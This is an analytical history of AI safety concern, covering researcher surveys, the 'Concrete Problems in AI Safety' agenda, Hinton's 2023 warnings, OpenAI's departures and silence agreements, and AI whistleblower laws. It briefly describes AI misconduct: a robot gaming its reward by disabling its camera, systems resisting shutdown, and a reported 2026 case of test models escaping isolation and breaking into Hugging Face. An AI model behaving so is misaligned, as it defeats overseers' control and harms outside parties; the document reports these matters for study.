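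In 2016 Etzioni tried to settle the matter by asking AAAI's 193 fellows when they expected superintelligence, meaning a machine much better than the best humans in nearly every field. He reported in MIT Technology Review that 80 had replied. None expected it within ten years, and 92.5 per cent thought it was more than 25 years away or would never come. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Etzioni had asked when it would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. They were right, because someone who expects superintelligence in thirty years can still want to start preparing for it now.

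Russell was much harder to discount than Bostrom because he had co-written the standard AI textbook. In 2014 he published a newspaper article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, urging people to take the risks of superintelligence seriously. That November he gave a more exact version of Wiener's argument about badly chosen purposes. A system that optimises an objective will often push anything the objective leaves out to an extreme value, if that helps. For example, a powerful driving program told only to reach the airport as fast as possible will sacrifice any amount of other people's safety to save a few seconds, because their safety doesn't count towards its score. The program would do this without malice, so Ng's remark about AI turning evil missed the point.

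### Puerto Rico and the first grants

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought researchers and their critics together in Puerto Rico. It kept reporters out so that people could speak freely. The participants produced an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", with a long list of suggested topics. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, Etzioni, Horvitz and Selman.

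The letter was mild enough that people who disagreed about superintelligence could all sign it. It mentioned pitfalls, presented safety as part of doing AI well, and did not call for any work to stop. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of how many researchers feared losing control, but they made it easier to raise the subject at a conference without sounding like a crank.

Within days, Elon Musk promised the institute $10 million, and in July 2015 it announced grants totalling about $7 million to 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided part of this money. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a policy research centre under Bostrom, but Dietterich and Manuela Veloso, who had both sat on the sceptical panel of 2009, also received grants.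 The programme cost about a seventh of what DARPA had spent on the first year of Strategic Computing, but it was a large sum for a subject with almost no academic funding.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley restated the fear of losing control of AI in terms their colleagues already used. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discussed accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. It described five research problems, using a cleaning robot as the example.

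| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| **Negative side effects** | Knock over a vase because going round it takes longer |
| **Reward hacking** | Cover a mess, or shut off its own camera, so that it sees nothing to clean |
| **Scalable oversight** | Throw out a phone with the sweet wrappers, because its owner cannot check every decision |
| **Safe exploration** | Try new ways of mopping and put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
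| **Distributional change** | Use habits that were safe in an office on a factory floor |

Chris Olah, who wrote the paper with five others, announced it on Google's research blog. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), he said that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that researchers needed to ground their concerns in real machine learning.

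This let researchers work on the problem without believing in superintelligence. A student could build a small simulated world, train a program in it, count how often it cheated and publish the result. Colleagues could then check the work and try to improve on it, as in most machine learning research. Two years later Sodhani (2018), writing on the Future of Life Institute's website, still called the paper one of the most important on AI safety. The institute was not neutral, but later researchers did organise a good deal of work around the five problems.

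The restatement also left out Weizenbaum's wish that his colleagues give up some projects altogether. A list of engineering problems assumes that someone will build the system and covers only how to build it well. That suited companies, which could hire safety researchers without slowing down. The original fear remained, even among the people who wrote the list. Paul Christiano, another of the six, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

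### What the funders built

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start a centre under Russell at Berkeley. In 2022 it gave about $5 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement the following year. It also supported AI Impacts, which ran the best-known surveys of researchers.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues studied how this community grew and traced many of its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Members met on web forums, took careers advice, entered prize competitions, made forecasts and wrote research papers. Ahmed and colleagues argued that these activities reinforced one another, because forum posts and forecasts made the danger seem urgent, careers advice sent people to work on it,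 and those people produced more papers and forecasts.

Such a community can mistake agreement among its own members for independent confirmation. But many young sciences fit the same description, and the source of a researcher's salary does not show whether the argument is wrong. Philanthropy better explains why the concern lasted. Weizenbaum had readers but no grants to pay younger people to continue his work, and CPSR ran short of money. People who worried about losing control of AI could make a living working on the problem without depending on the armed forces, although many went to work for AI companies.

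### What researchers told the pollsters

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading machine learning conferences for their forecasts. University College London ran a rival survey in 2024.

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Impacts, 2016** | 352 | 21% | Median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome: 5% |
| **AI Impacts, 2022** | 738 | 17% | Median chance that AI causes extinction or something similar: 5% |
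| **AI Impacts, 2023** | 2,778 | 15% | The same question: 5% |
| **UCL, 2024** | 4,260 | 4% to 8%, depending on the count | Existential risk is the main worry of 3% |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* contacted about 4,271 people. In 2023 the group wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked, according to its account of its methods.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the 2023 results in most detail, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. They asked others for the probability that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 per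 cent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the change of wording apparently doubled the median.

About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Thirty-five per cent said slower progress would make them most optimistic, while 38 per cent said faster progress would. After reading a summary of Russell's argument, 54 per cent said the problem it described was very important or among the most important in the field, but most did not think it more valuable to work on than other problems.

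Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts framed its questions and to its financial links with effective altruism. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered some of these objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 per cent of people who answered one question reached the end, so few quit when extinction came up. People who had thought little about the social effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the result. A later version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates.

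The 5 per cent is still not a reliable estimate of the danger. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed almost a million-fold depending on how the question was asked. AI researchers also have no special skill at forecasting. In 2023 they expected AI to need about 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, but AI was solving open problems within three years.

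O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, thought that asking for probabilities hid researchers' real concerns. Their UCL survey let people write down their biggest worry. Malicious use came first, with 10.6 per cent, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. But they counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4 per cent, so up to 7 per cent may have had something like Russell's problem in mind. They put their response rate at 7.6 per cent by including everyone who started the survey, while Grace's figure of 4 per cent counts only the responses they analysed.

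The two sets of results are compatible. A researcher who thinks there is one chance in twenty of catastrophe may still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a smaller survey of 111 experts, found that 78 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", one of the main arguments for the danger, which holds that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being switched off.

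The surveys suggest that researchers were already worried before 2023. In 2016, the year of Etzioni's poll, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. But the share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 70 per cent in 2023. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That question differs from the 2023 question about optimism, so the two figures do not measure how far opinion moved.

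### Spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. Later that month the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Bengio, Russell and Musk were among the more than 30,000 people who eventually signed, but no leading company paused.

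Hinton had not signed the letter, because he thought researchers in China would carry on if Americans stopped. He was 75 and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. On 1 May he told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He no longer believed, as he once had, that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away.

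One reason was that thousands of copies of a program can each study something different and then combine what they have learned by sharing the numbers that make up the network, while people can pass on knowledge only slowly, through language and example. Hinton also noted that large language models knew far more than any one person despite having many fewer connections than a brain, and he suspected that their way of learning might be better. These points concern capability and do not show that such machines would try to take over. For that, he relied on the familiar point that almost any goal is easier to reach with more control.

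The danger was not new to Hinton. The New Yorker reported that Bostrom asked him at a 2015 meeting why he continued his research if he expected governments to use it to terrorise people. Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

Bengio's views changed just as markedly. In May he published an essay on how AI systems might escape control, and he told the BBC that he felt "lost" about his life's work. On 30 May he and Hinton headed the list of signers of a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed.

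The three executives could sign the sentence because it committed them to nothing. Critics quoted in *Measuring the Machine* (2026) pointed out that some signers of the 2023 letters ran the companies and could have paused. The executives endorsed the warning without pausing, though they could answer that if one company stopped alone, it would only give a rival the lead. Governments responded more than companies did. In November 2023 Britain held an international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test advanced models, and the participating countries backed a scientific report on the risks, chaired by Bengio.

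### Two kinds of objection

LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta, called the fear that AI would take over "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023. He thought people were projecting their own drive for dominance onto machines. He compared designing safeguards for superintelligence to making jet engines safe in 1930, before anyone had built one. He expected engineers to make AI safe as they developed it, and not to build it if they couldn't.

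Russell's example of the driving program answers the argument about dominance, because the program does damage without any desire to dominate. The jet engine analogy is a better argument, since safety researchers do need a system to work on. But engineers can fix the next jet after a crash, whereas an AI that escaped control might prevent them from fixing it. LeCun's assurance that nobody would build an unsafe system is also hard to reconcile with the race to build AI, which continued despite the pause letter.

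Other researchers objected that the warnings distracted people from harm that AI was already doing. The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", and its listed authors, including Gebru and Mitchell, replied on 31 March. They agreed that companies should label machine-made text and images, but rejected the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds". They wrote that the harm came from companies that exploited workers, took data and concentrated power. *Measuring the Machine* records suspicions that some signers wanted regulation to keep out competitors, and quotes Joanna Bryson calling the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference".

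That suspicion is reasonable about executives, but it does not fit Hinton, who had just given up his post. The two concerns also do not always compete. Rules that force companies to document their training data or let outsiders test their models would help with both. But the concerns do compete for newspaper space and ministers' time, and in 2023 extinction received more of each.

### Why Hinton got a better hearing than Gebru

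Jeff Dean, who had defended Google's treatment of Gebru, thanked Hinton for his work and wished him well. Hinton told CNN that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving, and that Gebru's concerns were not "as existentially serious" as his own. He later told Rolling Stone that bias and discrimination needed urgent attention, but that being replaced by more intelligent machines was the greater threat. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise the 2018 Google walkout, told Fast Company that Hinton "didn't really show up" when Gebru and Mitchell were taking real risks.

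Google's behaviour is the easier part to explain. Gebru was still an employee when she challenged her managers over a paper relevant to Google's products, while Hinton left first and said on the day the news broke that Google had "acted very responsibly". Google dismissed Mitchell, a white woman, and Blake Lemoine, a white man, after open conflicts, so black women were not the only dissenters to lose their jobs there. Google's promotion of "Concrete Problems" in 2016 suggests that the content of a criticism mattered too. That paper dealt with how AI could go wrong, but did not suggest that the company should reconsider its main line of research.

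Hinton's seniority made his choice less risky. He was past the usual retirement age and had sold a company to Google for $44 million a decade earlier. Gebru had worked at Google for about two years and was still building her career.

Fame and timing probably mattered most to journalists and politicians. Russell, also a white man and known for a famous textbook, had made much the same case as Hinton since 2014 but never drew as much attention in a week. Gebru had warned about language models two years before the public had used one. When Hinton said in May 2023 that he was afraid, millions of people had talked to ChatGPT, and he was one of the scientists most responsible for it.

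The effects of sex and race are harder to isolate, because no white man of Gebru's age and rank made the same criticism of Google in the same month. Both clearly affected the abuse she received, and they may also partly explain some of the other factors. People may have listened to Hinton because he was eminent, for example, but his fame rested on five decades in a field that had few women and hardly any black researchers, so sex and race may have affected who had the chance to become eminent.

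Hinton warned of a far larger danger than Gebru did, one that would justify stopping the research altogether if he was right. But he named no culprit, asked for no particular product to change, and told reporters that he did not know how to solve the problem, so executives could agree with him without having to do anything. Gebru's advice on training data and model size would have obliged them to act almost immediately.

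## Safety departures and silence agreements at OpenAI, 2020–2025

People who left OpenAI often could not speak as freely as Geoffrey Hinton could after he left Google, because the company made them promise never to criticise it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. These terms became public in May 2024, while many of OpenAI's safety researchers were leaving and six months after the board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive.

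Altman, Elon Musk and others had founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that would develop AI for everyone's benefit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could raise money from investors, mostly Microsoft, and pay staff partly in equity. The non-profit's directors still controlled the subsidiary and owed their duty to the mission, not to the investors.

### The group that founded Anthropic

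On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years to start a new project with "a handful" of colleagues. Those who joined the project, which became Anthropic, included his sister Daniela and Chris Olah, his co-author on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

Neither side mentioned a quarrel. OpenAI said the new project would probably focus less on products and more on research, and Altman said he looked forward to working with the group. Amodei told his colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe AI. Because OpenAI had launched its first commercial product that year, many people assumed that the group objected to selling AI or to the deal with Microsoft. Amodei denied both in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. He said he had disagreed about how to do these things safely, and that arguing with someone else's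 vision was less productive than pursuing his own. By then he ran OpenAI's main rival, so his account was no more neutral than the 2020 announcement.

In May 2021 Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million from investors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Dustin Moskovitz. Few dissenters have had so much funding, and it allowed the founders to try to build AI the way they thought OpenAI should have. Other unhappy OpenAI researchers could later move to Anthropic. But the founders' departure also removed senior people who might have argued for caution inside OpenAI, and it added another company to the AI race.

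### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI announced that Altman was leaving and that Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, would temporarily replace him. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Four of them had voted to remove him: OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

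It is debatable whether the board's removal of Altman was ethical dissent. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had misinformed the board about the company's safety processes, and that she and her colleagues had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate, attributed the removal to a loss of trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. These accounts are compatible, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't believe what the chief executive tells them. But the directors were objecting to what they saw as Altman's dishonesty, not to any particular AI system.

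By 20 November, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the removal. The directors asked Amodei whether he would replace Altman and merge OpenAI with Anthropic, but he declined. Altman returned within five days. D'Angelo stayed on the board, but Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Fortune (2024) notes that the new directors came from technology and business.

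The letter is strong evidence that most of Altman's colleagues wanted him back, but it doesn't show why. Money was an obvious motive. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the deal would probably have collapsed without him. Microsoft had offered to hire them all, so they risked less by threatening to leave. But many also admired Altman, and the directors had never explained themselves. According to the signers, the directors had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who refused to sign, later said there had been pressure to sign.

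The directors had not publicly given a warning about safety, so the signers were not necessarily rejecting one. Still, the episode complicates Belfield's view that scarce talent gives AI workers power to restrain their employers. OpenAI's staff had that power and used it to defeat the directors, the only people with formal authority over the chief executive.

### Promised computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Alignment researchers need a lot of computing power to train and test large models, and they compete for it with colleagues developing products.

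The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, not what it would buy later. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 500 two years later, the promised 20 units would be 4 per cent of the total. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received even the promised amount.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do, but the team never got the computing power. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, records that OpenAI then confirmed to Wired that the team no longer existed. Leike joined Anthropic that month.

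*OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists other safety staff who had left, including William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe. In Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*, Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people working on long-term risks had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August. He was a critic of the company, and the figure does not show why each person left. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic that month and said he wanted to concentrate on alignment.

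OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking information. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI 8* (2024) summarises his account and warns that it is only one side of the story. Aschenbrenner says that he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI was badly protected against foreign spies, that he sent it to the board after a serious security incident, and that managers reprimanded him for doing so. He says the alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also says OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not sent the memo.

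If OpenAI did tell him that, it would be direct evidence of retaliation. But he has published no record of the conversation, and OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure. Without the document or the messages about it, outsiders cannot tell whether he broke a rule the company normally enforced.

### How leaving staff lost the right to criticise

Equity usually vests in stages over several years, meaning that employees gradually earn the right to keep it. The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave to departing staff made even vested equity conditional on silence. They worked as follows:

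1. New employees accepted equity under an agreement that required them to sign a "release of claims" when they left. This usually means a promise not to sue, so few people expected it to restrict what they could say.
2. When they resigned, a letter told them that they had 60 days to sign the release if they wanted to keep their vested equity.
3. The release offered no severance pay. All they got for signing was the equity they had already earned.
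4. In return, they promised not to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements meant to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise had no end date, and it covered true statements as well as false ones.
5. They also had to keep the terms secret from everyone except their immediate family and their legal, tax and accounting advisers.
6. If OpenAI could prove that they had broken these promises, it could take back the equity and make them pay its legal costs.

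The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024, in a report that Willison (2024) quotes. Its reporter later found that OpenAI had given at least two people only seven days to sign. When another person refused, the company warned that he would be excluded from future share sales. OpenAI was privately owned, so its staff could normally sell shares only when the company arranged a sale. By excluding someone from these sales, OpenAI could make their shares almost useless without cancelling them.

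Altman apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published documents from April 2023, bearing his signature, that gave the company the power to take back vested equity, as Business Insider reports. Altman may have signed them without reading every clause, so the signature does not prove that he lied. In an April 2025 court declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher then working for Anthropic, said that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025).

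His declaration accompanied a brief in which twelve former employees supported Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's plan to free its business from the non-profit's control. The following month, OpenAI said the non-profit would keep control, and cited its talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Those officials could have blocked the plan, so they probably influenced the decision more than the former staff did.

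OpenAI reversed the silence terms within a week. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May the company told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, except where OpenAI had promised not to criticise them in return. A commenter on LessWrong's *OpenAI: Fallout* pointed out that nobody could be sure everyone had received the message, because people still under the contract could not say so.

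Kokotajlo had done the most to expose the terms. He left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as AI approached human abilities, and he refused to sign the release. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, which he estimated was at least 85 per cent of his family's wealth. He was prepared to lose it, but OpenAI's reversal should have allowed him to keep it. He remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

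The reversal did not help people who leave before their equity vests. Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic in 2026, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had also used terms like OpenAI's. In July 2024 it admitted that some of its severance agreements had banned criticism, and said it would stop using the ban and let people who had signed raise safety concerns.

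### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024 thirteen present and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wrote that governments did not yet supervise these companies effectively, so employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. They asked companies to accept four principles:

- **No bans on criticism:** companies would not make or enforce agreements against criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested benefits.
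- **Anonymous reporting:** staff could raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body without revealing who they were.
- **Open criticism:** staff could also raise concerns in public if they protected trade secrets.
- **No retaliation as a last resort:** companies would not punish people who published confidential information about risks after other methods had failed.

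The fourth principle would have burdened companies the most, because an employee could decide that the other methods had failed even if managers had considered the complaint and disagreed with it. The signers tried to limit this by accepting that staff should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one existed, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

Seven signers gave their names. Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, was the only named signer still working at one of the companies. Six more people signed anonymously, including all four signers who still worked at OpenAI. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

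Reporters wanted more detail. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that Microsoft had apparently tried out GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, but later admitted that it had run a small trial in India before a joint safety board reviewed the model. Platformer also suggested that the signers' agreements might prevent them from saying more. That is plausible, but readers can't tell whether the signers are withholding something serious or have only vague concerns.

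OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and that staff already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. It had dropped the ban on criticism before the letter came out, but it did not promise to tolerate leaks of confidential information. In September, Saunders described the old exit terms to a Senate committee, where Toner and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed in 2021, also testified. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October.

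The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that some OpenAI employees had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They accused OpenAI of illegally discouraging staff from talking to regulators. The SEC pays whistleblowers up to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and its rules forbid companies from obstructing them.

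The exit papers support part of the complaint. Staff who signed could still give information to government agencies, but they gave up any money they might receive as a result. The employees also said that OpenAI's agreements required people to get its permission before disclosing confidential information to the authorities. That claim fits less well with the 2024 release, which expressly let people assist an investigation, though it may have been true of earlier contracts. The SEC has not publicly announced any action.

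### Dangerous but legal

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report a breach of the law. California's general law, for example, bars an employer from punishing someone who tells the government or a manager about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that many other states have similar rules, and that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers reports of fraud at publicly traded companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately owned in 2024.

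Whistleblower law did not cover risks that companies could legally take, which included most of what worried OpenAI's safety staff. Suppose a researcher discovers that her company tested a new model for only a week, too short a time to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. If no law requires a longer test, the company can legally release the model, and it may be able to dismiss her for telling an official. She would be in a stronger position if the company had lied to investors about the test, although the lie might be less dangerous than the model.

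Legislators have since tried to fill this gap in three places.

| | California's SB 53 | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU reporting channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | In force since January 2026 | A bill that Congress has not passed | Open since November 2025 |
| **Who is covered** | Staff who handle the risk of serious incidents; all employees if they report a breach of the law | Present and former employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers |
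| **What they can report** | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the law | Breaches of federal law and serious dangers to the public | Suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act |
| **Remedy for retaliation** | Court orders, legal fees and other remedies under state labour law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Remedies under national whistleblower laws, since August 2026 |
| **Known use** | No public case | None possible yet | No figures published by early 2026 |

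### California's law

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) a year later. The new law applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI and xAI as meeting that threshold in January 2026.

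The new protection covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger even if nobody has broken the law. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes that AI commits without meaningful human supervision, or AI that escapes control. The researcher in the example could probably report the biological danger if her job included assessing it, but a colleague who happened to see the test results might not be able to.

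San Francisco Public Press found that legislators narrowed these protections in early September 2025, shortly before the final vote. Earlier drafts covered any employee, contractor or board member. A California Assembly analysis confirms that contractors lost their protection, although companies often use them to test models. The law protects employees with certain duties who report a catastrophic risk before harm occurs, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe the risk exists. San Francisco Public Press is therefore wrong to say that the law generally protects people only after harm has occurred.

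The law protects the employees it covers if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, but not if they go to a newspaper. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell their directors about the reports every quarter. The second principle in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is similar, but it would also let employees report to an independent body.

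An employee who sues only has to show that the report contributed to their punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. That would help someone in Aschenbrenner's position, because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. The fine for retaliation is $10,000, according to the Institute for Law & AI, so a lawsuit is a bigger threat to a large company. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law does not expressly provide for compensatory or punitive damages, though the law leaves remedies under other state laws available.

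Nobody is publicly known to have sued under SB 53's new provisions. Employees may have made confidential reports, but the attorney general's first summary of these is not due until 2027. The nearest public case is Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026). Devin Kim, an engineer, says that xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly warned that its chatbot, Grok, posed risks of discrimination and danger to the public. According to BAMLawCA's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, he was dismissed in September 2025, days before he was due to present his findings to the company's leaders. SB 53 was not yet in force, so he sued under an older California law. The timing is suggestive, but a court still has to establish why xAI dismissed him.

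The law's definitions have already excluded one serious event. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and that its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, write that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York relies on its existing whistleblower law, which protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety and does not require 50 possible victims.

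### The federal bill and the European channel

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect people who report dangers, whether to the federal government or within their company, and would stop employers from making staff sign these rights away. Grassley's press release, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cites restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for the bill, which therefore addresses what happened at OpenAI more directly than SB 53 does. Twenty-two groups supported it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* shows that the bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026.

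The European Commission opened a whistleblower channel for the AI Act in late November 2025. People with a professional connection to an AI developer can report anonymously in any official EU language, according to Pingen (2026), *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Commission aims to tell them within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it has done about their report. For the first eight months they had confidentiality but no automatic legal protection, and the Commission warned that employers could still punish them for breaking non-disclosure agreements, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*.

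Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have applied to reports about the AI Act. Unlike California's, they can protect someone who goes public when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But most staff at the leading companies work in the United States, where a European ban on retaliation may be hard to enforce.

A legal right to report is also of little use if employees think nobody competent will read their reports. In early results from a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, very few people working at AI companies trusted the government to handle a report quickly and knowledgeably. California's attorney general has started to address this by recruiting an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*.

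## The 2026 staff letter and resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a danger to officials or managers. The insiders who objected in 2026 usually addressed the public, and much of the conduct that worried them was lawful.

### Two resignations in February

Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, announced his resignation in an open letter on 9 February. He wrote that the world was "in peril" from AI and biological weapons, among other things. He also said he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the company, how hard it is to act on one's values. He gave no example, so readers could not tell whether he thought Anthropic had broken a particular promise.

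Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI the same day, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, she said she did not consider advertising immoral, but expected it to put OpenAI under growing pressure to exploit what people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs. She suggested alternatives, such as using income from business customers to pay for free accounts, which gave managers specific proposals to accept or reject. This was ethical dissent but not alignment dissent, because a company can exploit its users with an AI system it fully controls. There is no sign that either resignation changed a company's decision.

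### The request in "Pacing the Frontier"

By summer, insiders were arguing about AI that does AI research. In June Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, said developers and governments needed a way to slow or pause frontier development together (Quartz, 2026). They thought AI systems might soon design their own successors. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

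On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that once AI automates AI research, its abilities might grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They said competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" this kind of development.

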